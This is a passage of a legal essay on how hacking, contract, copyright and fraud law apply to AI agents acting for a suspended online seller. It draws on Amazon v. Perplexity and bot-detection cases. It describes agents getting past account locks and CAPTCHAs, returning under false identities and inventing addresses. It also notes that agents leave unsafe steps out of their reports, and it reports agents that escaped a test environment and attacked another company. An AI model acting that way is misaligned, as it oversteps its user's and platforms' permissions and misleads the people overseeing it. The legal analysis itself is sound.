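One objection is that owners can refuse people without using a password. A shop open to everyone can still ban a known shoplifter, and an unlocked door doesn't excuse the shoplifter's return. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann argues in *Consenting to Computer Use* (2016) that authorization depends on what the owner allows, not on what the user does. If so, a letter to a particular user can refuse access as clearly as a password can. Power Ventures also fits this view, because the decisive event was Facebook's letter.

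Platforms also have a practical reason to want more legal protection than a password rule provides. Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman accepts that server operators need legal backing against hostile attacks, but expects them to claim more than they need whenever the law gives them such power.

Anti-abuse systems create another difficulty for Kerr because the line between authentication and other checks has blurred. A login page may receive the right password and still refuse entry because the device is new or the requests come too quickly. The marketplace's lock on the seller's account is part of authentication if the marketplace suspected that a thief was using the account, but not if it knew who she was and suspected her of fraud. "Unusual activity" could mean either, so her agent might not be able to tell which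 side of the line it was on, even under a clear rule about authentication.

I think Kerr's test works best for people who have never had a relationship with the site. Unlike a passing visitor, an account holder whom the platform has personally told to stay away knows they are unwelcome, and a court can consider that without making every breach of the terms of use a crime.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

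Amazon brought the first major test of the Act against a shopping agent. According to Smith's opinion, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the Comet browser's 2025 release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store. After the release, Comet's assistant began shopping on Amazon for users who asked it to. Amazon objected again, sent a cease-and-desist letter at the end of October 2025 and sued in November.

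Much of the dispute concerned the Comet browser's user-agent string. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if the string had revealed it. The parties disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon had blocked the assistant once.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while the case continues. She had called it a close decision at the hearing. In her view, Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. This is the same reasoning as in Power Ventures. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction while it considered the case.

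The judges had difficulty choosing an analogy. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which it then used to enter Amazon's computers, according to a Stockopedia news report. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On August 4, all three judges agreed to lift the injunction. They concluded that Amazon was unlikely to prove the first element because it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant as her tool. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), no appeals court had decided this question before.

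Smith reasoned that the Act punishes "whoever" gains access, and that this word refers to people and organisations, so the assistant can't be the one who gains access. Perplexity would therefore have to have entered Amazon's computers through the assistant. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for what to do next. The judges did not consider this exchange to be entry into Amazon's servers, and the opinion relies on EFF's point that only the user's browser contacts Amazon.

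The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's interpretation might have made the users criminals too, for helping Perplexity gain access, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

Amazon's best response was that Perplexity makes the decisions. A browser that autofills an address enters what the user would otherwise have typed, whereas the assistant chooses where to click, on instructions from Perplexity's servers. Perplexity replied that any intent behind those clicks belonged to the user. The court's answer depends heavily on which computer sends the request. A court can easily establish this, but it seems a rather accidental basis for deciding who is responsible.

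### How the court distinguished Power Ventures

Power had also acted through its users' accounts with their consent, but it lost. Smith answers that the court in 2016 assumed, without deciding, that Power had accessed Facebook's computers, and focused on whether Power had authorization. The new opinion introduces this as the first of several differences but does not spell out a second.

The law firm Cooley draws a more technical distinction in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. Power's own systems caused messages to appear directly on Facebook, while Perplexity's instructions went through the user's computer. On this reading, an agent that runs in a browser on its developer's servers would be much closer to Power than to Perplexity, even if it looked the same to the user as Perplexity's product.

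Power Ventures therefore remains in force. If a court finds that a developer did access a platform's computers, a cease-and-desist letter can still end the developer's permission, regardless of what the users want. McCarthy, who welcomed the ruling, notes that some people had hoped it would revoke Power Ventures, but it did not.

The judges also limited their decision to this assistant, on these facts, under the Act and its Californian counterpart. They did not rule out other kinds of claim, and a different record might show that Perplexity controls the assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers. They left the remaining elements, including loss, undecided. Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service.

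Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The usual deadline to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case is 90 days later, December 9, 2026. All these rulings concern the temporary injunction, and the appeals court sent the case back to the trial court.

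Several outside groups filed friend-of-the-court (amicus) briefs. Besides EFF and its partners, the American Civil Liberties Union, its Northern California branch and the Knight First Amendment Institute supported Perplexity, as the cover of the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) shows. They asked the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the Knight Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

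The opinion also lists briefs from five trade associations, but not which side they supported. The associations represent software and information companies, retailers, digital publishers, news publishers and airlines. They presumably supported Amazon, because most of their members run websites that agents visit.

### The exposure of a locked-out user

The shoppers in Amazon's case had working accounts and were free to use them, so treating them as the ones who accessed the site created little legal risk for them under the Act. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against those users instead. The opinion addresses this only through its reference to terms of service.

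A locked-out seller is in a worse position. If she is the person who accesses the marketplace, and the marketplace has withdrawn her permission, she meets both the access and the lack-of-authorization elements. The ruling that protects the developer may thus leave her exposed to liability for what her agent does. The opinion doesn't discuss suspended users, so a court could still extend the opinion's sympathy for ordinary shoppers to her.

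Her intent would then matter a great deal. If she tells the agent to return under her cousin's name and it does, she plainly meant to get back in. If she asks only for help with her account and the agent chooses the false identity by itself, she has accessed the marketplace, on the court's theory, but did not intend to do it that way. The agent is a tool and the developer has not accessed anything, so possibly nobody has violated the Act.

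"Get my shop back, whatever it takes" falls between these cases. A court might infer that she accepted a risk of unlawful access, but the Act requires intentional access, and accepting a risk usually falls short of intent. Much would depend on what she knew, and she may not know what happened, because agents often leave unsafe steps out of their final reports. If she finds out and sends the agent back with the same instructions, a defence based on not knowing becomes much weaker.

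The civil claim would face a different obstacle, because the ruling treats one developer's conduct as the separate conduct of many users. Suppose all 9,475 blocked users of the invented platform send the same agent to a marketplace, and each user's agent takes $20 of staff time to investigate. The total cost is $189,500. The marketplace could easily meet the $5,000 minimum in a claim against the developer if the developer counted as the one gaining access, but it could show a loss of only $20 against any single user.

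Even the larger figure might not be enough. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court described loss mainly in terms of technological harm, such as damaged files. Courts may disagree about how much investigation time counts as loss when an agent has damaged nothing.

A developer may also be liable, because anyone who deliberately helps another person commit a federal crime can be guilty of aiding and abetting it. A company that builds a general browsing assistant would rarely intend to help a suspended user break in, but a company that advertised an agent for getting past suspensions would find it harder to deny that intent. Goldman also recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied ticket-buying software and gave its customers continuing help. He suggests that courts will examine more closely what agent companies do for their users and may at some point treat the company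 as the one acting, although nobody can yet tell where that point is.

### Suspensions, challenges and flagged transactions

The Act applies differently depending on what the marketplace has blocked. These are my own readings of the case law, for a seller who deals with an American marketplace:

| What happened | What the seller may still do | Riskiest response | Likely strength of a CFAA claim |
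|---|---|---|---|
| The marketplace suspended her account | Read public pages, appeal | Re-enter through somebody else's login | Strong if the message clearly withdrew her permission |
| She failed to enter a code sent to her phone | Request a new code, contact support | Get into the account without the code | Strong, because the code is authentication |
| Her agent failed a picture puzzle | Solve the puzzle herself | Let the agent find a way past it | Disputed |
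| The marketplace flagged one payment | Use the rest of her account | Resubmit the payment with false details | Weak, though fraud law may apply |

A suspension comes closest to the facts of *Power Ventures* and *Nosal*. The message has to make it reasonably clear that the marketplace has withdrawn the seller's permission, and "unusual activity" may not. If the marketplace writes "You may no longer sell here", the seller knows that it has refused her personally, and opening an account in her cousin's name becomes much riskier. She could argue that the registration page is open to everyone. But if registration requires proof of identity, using a false identity bypasses an actual access restriction.

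One retry after a temporary lock is different, because the agent enters the right password at the ordinary login page and lets the marketplace decide whether to admit the seller. If the lock is still in place, the agent doesn't get in, and if it has lifted, the seller has permission again. The Act also covers attempts, but it would be strange to treat an open login request with the seller's own credentials as attempted unauthorized access.

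Under Kerr's distinction, bypassing a code sent to the seller's phone resembles using a stolen password, because the code checks that she is the account holder. A picture puzzle doesn't identify anyone, so Kerr would treat it as an obstacle that slows programs down. Prosecutors have taken a stricter view. In *United States v. Lowson* (2010), they charged ticket resellers whose software had got past Ticketmaster's puzzles, and a judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss the charges. The defendants then pleaded guilty, so no appeals court reviewed the theory, and the case predates *Van Buren*. It still shows that bypassing a puzzle can lead to prosecution.

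A seller whose transaction is flagged usually keeps her access to the marketplace. She can still log in, and the marketplace has declined only to process one payment or publish one listing. Entering a false address to get the transaction through would be evasion. But because she is allowed to edit her own address, under *Van Buren* she has probably not exceeded her authorized access by entering a false one. A separate part of the Act punishes access with intent to defraud, but that too requires the access to be unauthorized.

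The Act can also reach more honest conduct. An agent that signs all its requests and submits only true information might still violate the Act by entering a private account after the marketplace had directly told the seller and her agent to stay out. An agent guided only by the Act would therefore learn when entry is legally risky, but not whether what it submits is honest.

### Presuming that an agent has its user's permission

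One proposal is for the law to presume that an agent may access whatever its user may access. If a seller may view her orders, her agent could view them for her unless the marketplace showed why it should not. Under Power Ventures, an ordinary user's consent is not enough once the platform objects, and the presumption would reverse that. An agent would also have the same status on a developer's servers as on the user's laptop, so courts would not have to determine which computer sent each request.

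The presumption is limited because users can't pass on permission they don't have. Before the lock, it would help the seller if the marketplace objected to her agent merely because it was an agent. After a suspension, neither she nor her agent would be authorized to use the account, though the agent could still submit her appeal through a form that remains open to her.

The marketplace would also need to know that the agent's user is the real account holder, because a thief with the seller's password can send an agent that may look the same to the marketplace as hers. The draft AI AGENT Act, as summarised by Senator Warner's office (2026), deals with part of this problem. It would require agents to make clear to other companies' websites that they have valid authorization. The FTC would keep a registry of trusted agents, and NIST would identify technical standards for authentication.

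This is nearly the opposite of a presumption, because the agent has to show its permission instead of having it assumed. The two could work together if a website had to presume that a registered agent with a verified user is authorized, but could still question one that offers no proof. Even so, a platform that refuses all agents for commercial reasons could satisfy such a rule by giving another reason for each refusal, unless the law also required its reasons to be honest.

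### The Hawley–Murphy bill

US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, presented the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. The bill would directly address the gap that appears when an agent does something nobody asked for. Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, uses the word "announced", while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the senators have introduced the bill.

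The bill followed disclosures that AI agents had broken into outside systems, including government websites. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But no employee had told the agents to do it. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look to the current Act for a charge.

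Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, disagrees about later incidents. He told Johnson that only the first company to experience such a hack could plausibly claim it hadn't known its agents might do this. His argument shows that companies know about the danger in general, but it's less clear that a company intends a particular intrusion because it knows its agents sometimes hack other systems.

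The bill would avoid this problem by requiring less than intent. The fullest account is a Chinese-language report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). The bill would amend the CFAA so that operators face criminal and civil liability if they know their agent will recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. Developers would face the same liability if they knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute either group.

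The phrase about operators is puzzling, because knowing that something will happen goes beyond recklessness. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), written just before the announcement, gives a simpler description, in which companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Under that version, the seller's instruction to do "whatever it takes" could be dangerous for her, particularly if she knew that her agent had broken into an account before.

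Her liability would still depend on whether the agent had hacked anything. Updating an address or filing an appeal isn't hacking, however recklessly she uses the agent, and the reports don't indicate that the bill changes what counts as authorization. The bill would affect the developer more. Under the Perplexity ruling, a developer can argue that it never entered the platform's computers. Under the bill, its liability would depend instead on whether it had taken reasonable precautions, and a developer whose logs showed agents repeatedly working around account locks would struggle to claim it had no reason to know.

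## Terms of service, circumvention rules and other law

A platform that can't treat an agent's conduct as hacking may still have other claims. The Ninth Circuit left Amazon free to restrict agents through its terms of service, and Martinez and colleagues note that copyright and tort claims may also work. A user can break a contract by doing what she agreed not to do, even if nobody is harmed. Fraud requires a falsehood, trespass usually requires harm, and circumvention rules require a barrier.

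### What users agree to

US courts usually enforce online terms if the site displays them clearly and the user does something that signals agreement, such as ticking a box. A link at the bottom of the page is rarely enough unless the user knew about the terms. The seller presumably ticked a box when she opened her shop, so the terms bind her whether or not she read them. They probably also bind her if her agent ticks the box, because almost every US state has a law that lets software form a contract for the person using it.

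Terms of service are harder to enforce against a visitor who hasn't logged in. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California held that Meta's terms, as then worded, did not prohibit Bright Data from collecting public data while logged out.

eBay's wording is broader. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI "Buy For Me" Agents* sets the old and new versions side by side. The old one already prohibited robots and "other automated means" from accessing eBay for any purpose without its permission. The version in force since February 20, 2026 adds "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" and anything that tries to place orders without human review. These are only examples of what the clause covers, so an agent that opens an eBay help page for a locked-out seller breaks the agreement, and would have done so under the old version too. After the Amazon ruling, Sheridan, Brooks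 and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Really at the Keyboard*, advised other retailers to ban agents explicitly, so more such clauses may follow.

Many terms of service also forbid users to test a site's defences. A 2024 copy of the *Website Terms of Use* of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, forbids visitors to "probe, scan, test the vulnerability of" any system. A planned series of login variations could breach such a clause even if every detail in it were true.

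On returning after a ban, Meta's *Disabling accounts* lists "accounts created to get around our restrictions" among those the company disables as soon as it finds them. Meta is milder about automation. Under *Account Integrity*, it may ask for more information when someone creates or uses an account by automated means, which gives an honest user a chance to explain.

The platform's quickest remedy is to close the account, which it can do without going to court. If it sues for breach of contract, damages normally cover only the loss that the breach caused, so no marketplace will sue because the seller's agent wasted $20 of staff time. A court can also issue an injunction, which is more serious because disobeying it is contempt of court.

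### What LinkedIn won from hiQ

hiQ, the company that collected public LinkedIn profiles, did well under the hacking law and badly under contract law. Besides copying profiles automatically, it paid temporary workers to log in and check that it had matched the right people. When LinkedIn discovered these workers, they created false accounts.

Judge Edward Chen found that both practices breached LinkedIn's user agreement, as Neuburger (2022) reports in *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn's Terms Prohibiting Scraping*. hiQ pointed to a passage telling members that others could see and copy what they shared. The judge answered that warning members about copying doesn't permit anyone to copy by forbidden means.

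The judge did not hold hiQ liable for the copying at that stage, because a jury could have decided that LinkedIn had given up its right to object. LinkedIn may have known about the copying since 2014 and done little to stop it, and it had let its employees attend hiQ's conferences. But the judge did find hiQ liable for the false accounts, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. A marketplace that has knowingly tolerated agents for years might therefore struggle to enforce its ban against the seller's agent, but it can hardly have tolerated a false identity that it didn't know about.

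The companies settled in December 2022. In their *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022), hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on automated access without permission and on fake accounts. It also had to delete its code and the data it had collected. hiQ accepted that LinkedIn could establish liability under the hacking law too, but ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022) points out that this sets no precedent, because the parties agreed to it.

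Intent matters much less in contract law than under the CFAA, so the seller has probably broken her agreement even if her agent returns under a false name without being told to. hiQ argued that it was not responsible for its contractors, but the judge disagreed because they had registered the false identities on hiQ's instructions. An agent that acts without instructions is a harder case, but a seller who hands her account to software will still find it difficult to argue that she is not responsible for what it does.

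The agent's developer usually has no contract with the marketplace over the seller's account. The marketplace could instead accuse the developer of tortious interference, which means deliberately causing someone else to break a contract. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists this among the claims that the Amazon ruling left open.

### When bot detection protects a copyrighted work

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law from 1998, forbids people to circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Congress was thinking of encrypted films and software, but the wording is general enough for companies to use it against bots. The definitions that Judge Sidney Stein (2025) quotes in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* require that:

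- the measure guards a work protected by copyright;
- a visitor normally has to supply information, or go through some process, to reach the work;
- the measure operates with the copyright owner's authority;
- the defendant avoids, bypasses or disables it without that authority.

The publisher Ziff Davis failed on the second and fourth points. It accused OpenAI of ignoring its robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. Stein compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn and isn't circumvented when someone walks past it.

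In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), a federal judge in California concluded that Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA probably counted as an access control under section 1201, because buyers had to solve it before they could reach the ticket pages. Ticketmaster owned the copyright in those pages, so the copyright owner had clearly authorized the CAPTCHA. The Ninth Circuit went further in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold a program that played Blizzard's game World of Warcraft automatically, and Blizzard used detection software to keep such programs out. The court held that the detection software controlled access to parts of the game, and that MDY violated section 1201 by selling a program that avoided it.

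Two recent cases concern SearchGuard, the system Google uses to keep bots out of its search results. SerpApi sells those results to other businesses, and Google sued it under section 1201 in December 2025. Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), wrote in *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping* that SearchGuard protected "others' copyrighted content", and this description became the weak point of the case.

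PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reports that in July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers permanently dismissed Google's claims against SerpApi over search results that contain nothing under copyright. Some results do include copyrighted pictures, but Google had not shown that the pictures' owners had authorized SearchGuard, its system for blocking bots. The judge accepted that Google had adequately described circumvention. SerpApi (2026) argued in its next brief that it would be strange for Google to need anyone's permission to block bots on its own website. Websites normally do block bots without asking anyone's permission, which is a good reason to doubt that copyright law is the right tool for defending bot detection.

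The judge dismissed the rest of the case on November 9, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). She gave Google until November 30 to amend its complaint or lose the case for good. She did not rule that SerpApi's conduct was lawful, as Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*.

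Reddit has done better in New York with a claim about the same system, where a federal judge allowed most of its section 1201 case against SerpApi and Perplexity to continue on July 31, 2026. The defendants argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that any human may read. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court compared SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to open for residents but not for anyone else. Reddit had also described specific terms in its agreement with Google that required Google to protect Reddit's content, which supplied the authority missing from Google's own case. The court thought Perplexity might itself be a circumventor because it allegedly ran the searches and set their parameters.

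The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because both judges accepted that getting past bot detection can be circumvention. They differed mainly over whether the plaintiff had shown that copyright owners authorized the detection. Both rulings came at an early stage, when a court assumes the plaintiff's account of the facts is true.

Whether any of this applies to the seller depends on what her lock protects. It keeps her out of a shop, and she doesn't want to copy the marketplace's pages. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a case about garage door remotes, a federal appeals court required a reasonable connection between the circumvention and copyright infringement. Under that standard, a section 1201 claim against her should fail. But the Ninth Circuit rejected the requirement in the Blizzard case, so a marketplace in California could try Ticketmaster's approach and argue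 that the pages behind the login are its own copyrighted works. The New York court did not choose between the two positions.

If such a claim succeeded, the plaintiff could ask for $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving any loss, so forty acts would cost between $8,000 and $100,000. The section has exemptions for security research but none for users whom a platform has blocked by mistake.

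### Ticket limits

The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 forbids circumventing a security measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or its rules about the order in which people buy. The measure doesn't have to protect a copyrighted work. The Act also forbids reselling tickets obtained this way if the reseller took part in the circumvention or should have known of it. Someone who gets around the limits by hand can also break the law, because its wording doesn't require a bot.

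The FTC brought its first cases in 2021, against three New York ticket brokers. The settlements imposed $31 million in penalties, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest. Enforcement increased after President Trump called for it in an executive order in March 2025. That August the FTC sued the broker Key Investment Group, accusing it of using thousands of accounts to buy almost 380,000 tickets in little more than a year. In September the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleging among other things that the companies had knowingly let brokers exceed the limits.

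The Act may penalize people whom a site wrongly flags as bots. Suppose a fan wants one ticket and the site mistakes her for a bot. If her agent gets past the check and buys the ticket, she may have broken the Act even though she stayed within the purchase limit, because the check exists to enforce that limit. Her agent can safely contact the ticket office or ask her to complete the check herself.

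The Act does not cover the seller's shop unless her lock concerns buying or reselling event tickets. No general federal law protects every website's security checks in the same way, though H.R. 9915 would restrict undisclosed bots on all websites.

### Burdening someone else's server

Trespass to chattels is an old civil wrong of interfering with someone's movable property. US courts began applying it to computers in the 1990s. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge in California ordered an auction-comparison site to stop sending eBay about 100,000 automated requests a day. The requests made up less than 2% of eBay's traffic, but the judge worried that other companies would do the same if he allowed it.

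The California Supreme Court set a higher bar for trespass in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former employee had sent emails criticising Intel to as many as 35,000 of its staff. The court held that this was not trespass, because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. It did not count the time employees spent reading them as harm to the computers.

The tort still appears in disputes over automated access. hiQ accepted liability for it in the settlement, and Reddit (2025) mentions in its complaint against SerpApi that it has also sued Anthropic for trespass to chattels. But those cases involve large-scale copying, and account recovery rarely involves enough traffic to cause harm. Even the 28,425 varied attempts by the invented platform's blocked users would be less than a third of the requests Bidder's Edge sent in a day, and servers are far more powerful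 now. Giving a single false address is a clearer case of evasion than those attempts, but it doesn't burden a server.

### False information

US wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property by false statements, using electronic communication across state lines. The statement must be material, meaning capable of influencing the decision, and the person must intend to deceive. An address that an agent picks because it seems likely to pass a fraud check is material almost by definition.

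The seller's plan to deliver every order, so that nobody loses anything, may not be a defence to fraud. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a contractor who had lied to win public contracts and then done the work. It held that tricking someone into a transaction can be fraud even if the deceiver doesn't intend to leave them worse off. The seller has a better argument that she only wanted access to her account, since it is unclear whether such access counts as property. That argument is weaker if the marketplace also lends money to its sellers or pays them before buyers receive their goods. If she sends her cousin's identity documents, identity theft laws may also apply.

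English law deals more directly with lies told to machines. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false statement to gain money or other property, or to expose someone else to a loss. Submitting a statement to a system designed to respond to it can count under the Act, whether or not a human is involved. So it would be no defence that only a classifier processed a false address.

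A true correction can't be fraud, even if the seller hopes to gain from it, because it contains no falsehood. As under the CFAA, much depends on what she knows. Her legal risk is far greater if she learns that her agent invented an address and keeps the account open anyway.

### Computer misuse in the UK and the EU

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Unlike the part of the CFAA that Amazon relied on, this offence doesn't require the person to obtain any information, and an attempt the system rejects can be enough.

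The prosecution must prove knowledge, which is as difficult here as under the CFAA if the seller has seen only the words "unusual activity". One retry with her own password is consistent with believing that she is still allowed access.

Opening a system to everyone does not permit every use of it. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court held that a company which accepts email consents to receiving ordinary messages, but not a flood of email intended to disrupt its system. Similarly, the owner of a login page presumably consents to a customer trying her password, but not to an agent trying thousands of combinations.

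The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish intentional access without right when it involves infringing a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Its preamble adds that breaking a user policy or terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability. That largely answers, for the EU, a question the US Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren*. The directive sets only a minimum, so national laws can be stricter. Where they follow it closely, it is not a crime for an agent to open a help page against the terms, but getting past an account lock may be.

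### Terms that nobody reads

It seems unfair to judge the seller, or her agent, by terms that hardly anyone reads. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network, and almost all of them accepted terms that required them to hand over their first-born child. On a real network, reading more carefully might not have helped. Meta's Oversight Board found that the company's rules on account bans were scattered over several pages and sometimes contradicted each other, according to Courthouse News' *Meta 'supreme court' calls for clear rules on account bans*. If breaking such terms counted as misconduct, nearly everyone would be guilty, and a platform could create new kinds of misconduct by changing its terms.

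The objection is convincing about general terms but much weaker against a notice of suspension, which is short, addressed to one person, and about something that has already happened. A seller who reads "You may no longer sell here" can't claim that it was hidden in a long document. A message that mentions only "unusual activity" is too vague to count as such a notice.

Agents complicate the objection a little, because an agent can read forty pages of terms in seconds and so can't claim that nobody reads them. But an agent that treated every clause as an absolute prohibition could not even look up eBay's advice on locked accounts, and that restriction would not protect eBay. A sensible agent would tell the seller that the terms restrict agents and let her take the harmless steps herself. After a specific suspension, the agent should not try to regain access except through an appeal.

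### The seller's options under each rule

The table covers a case in which the marketplace bans agents in its terms and has locked the seller's account. No court has decided such a case, so the entries are estimates. They leave out the BOTS Act, which would matter only if the seller dealt in event tickets. If she took the first four steps herself, there would be no contract problem.

| Step | Contract | Section 1201 | Trespass to chattels | Fraud | UK and EU computer-misuse law |
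|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the help pages | Technical breach by using an agent | No, unless the agent gets past a bot check | No | No | No |
| Wait and retry the login once | Technical breach | No | No | No | Unlikely |
| Correct the address | Technical breach, though terms often require accurate details | No | No | No | No |
| File an appeal | Technical breach | No | No | No, if it is truthful | No |
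| Send varied attempts | Likely breach of rules against probing | Doubtful | Only if they impair the server | Possible if any details are false | Possible if she knows she has no permission |
| Return under another identity | Clear breach | Doubtful | Unlikely | Possible, especially if money is at stake | Likely in the UK if she knows she is barred; in the EU, if she also infringes a security measure |

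## Permission to test someone else's system

The riskiest steps in that table are ordinary work for security testers. Companies pay them to send varied attempts to a login page, open accounts under invented names and try to get false details past a fraud check. This is acceptable mainly because the owner has agreed to it. But some researchers test websites without asking the owner, for instance to look for discrimination, and many people think this is right. If an uninvited test can be legitimate, the seller's agent might describe its own attempts as one.

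### What testers agree with the owner

In security, red-teaming means testing defences by trying to defeat them. AI developers have borrowed the term for attempts to make a model misbehave, which people sometimes make without the developer's explicit consent.

Suppose the marketplace hires a security firm to find out whether a seller it has banned could return. A careful agreement would include:

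- consent from somebody with authority over the system;
- a written scope, listing the systems, accounts and methods the testers may use, and the dates;
- limits on harm, such as using only test accounts and staying away from real buyers' data;
- a stopping rule, so that the testers stop once they have shown that a banned seller could return, or as soon as something breaks;
- a report to the marketplace, so that it can fix what they found.

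Permission to test a system has to come from someone with authority over it. In 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired two testers to try to break into courthouses at night. A county sheriff arrested them inside one, and a dispute followed over whether the state could authorize this at a county building. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. The seller's agent is in a weaker position than those testers because the seller has no authority over the marketplace's systems.

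The scope of the permission matters even when the owner has clearly consented. If the agreement covers only the login page, a tester who finds a way from there into the payment system should report it and go no further.

### Bug bounties and safe harbours

A bug bounty programme is a standing offer to pay strangers who report security flaws. The company doesn't negotiate with each tester, so its published policy takes the place of an individual agreement. Many policies include a safe harbour, a promise to treat good-faith research as authorized and not to take legal action over it.

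HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other organisations, enables its standard safe harbour by default for new programmes. Its *Safe Harbor* recommends that the promise cover good-faith research even if the researcher had not accepted any terms beforehand. The organisation shouldn't be able to withdraw the promise retroactively or decide by itself that a researcher acted in bad faith. Researchers should ask before doing anything borderline.

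The details vary by company. GitHub promises not to pursue civil or criminal action over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy, and grants a limited exemption from its site policies. Without such an exemption, researchers could break a company's terms of service by doing what the company invited them to do. IBM (2025) requires researchers to avoid harming IBM, individuals or the public.

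A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. If the marketplace buys its risk scores from another firm, its safe harbour doesn't permit anyone to test that firm's systems. GitHub partly protects researchers from third parties by passing on a researcher's identity only with written permission, and by sharing even anonymous details of a report only if the third party first promises not to take legal action.

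### Whether fraud and abuse systems are in scope

According to HackerOne, adopting a safe harbour does not change which systems a programme covers. A marketplace can therefore promise to protect researchers and still exclude its anti-abuse system. Many programmes exclude spam, social engineering of staff, missing rate limits and ways around CAPTCHAs.

Companies have some good reasons to treat security flaws and fraud classifier misses differently. If a researcher reports that one customer can open another's order history, engineers can reproduce the flaw and repair it. A report that one bad account got past a fraud classifier is less useful, because the company already expects every classifier to make some mistakes. Tests on a live fraud system can also look exactly like fraud and may end up in the system's training data.

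Some companies want outsiders to report ways around their anti-abuse systems. In 2018, Google extended its reward programme to methods of getting past its abuse, fraud and spam systems, though it doesn't pay for individual examples of abuse. Engineers can fix the weakness that a general method exploits, and outsiders may find methods that the company's own staff have missed.

An agent therefore has to read the programme's scope. If the scope doesn't mention the fraud system, the agent should ask the company before testing it, as HackerOne expects people to do. If the scope includes the fraud system, the agent may look for weaknesses and report them, but this permission doesn't allow a suspended user to resume trading by exploiting one.

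### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022, the Department of Justice announced a policy that for the first time directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. According to Johnson, the change was partly the work of Leonard Bailey, the former official who doubts that the current Act covers agents' hacks.

The policy is in the Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, a section of the manual for federal prosecutors. To count as good-faith security research, access to a computer has to meet three conditions:

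- the person accesses it "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith;
- they do so in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public;
- they use what they learn "primarily" to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer.

Looking for flaws in order to extort money from the owner does not qualify, whatever the person calls it.

The policy also bars prosecutors from arguing that someone exceeded authorized access merely by breaking the terms of service of a website open to the public. Its examples include embellishing a dating profile and creating fictional accounts on hiring sites. On this reading, the seller commits no federal crime by using an agent on a site whose terms forbid agents.

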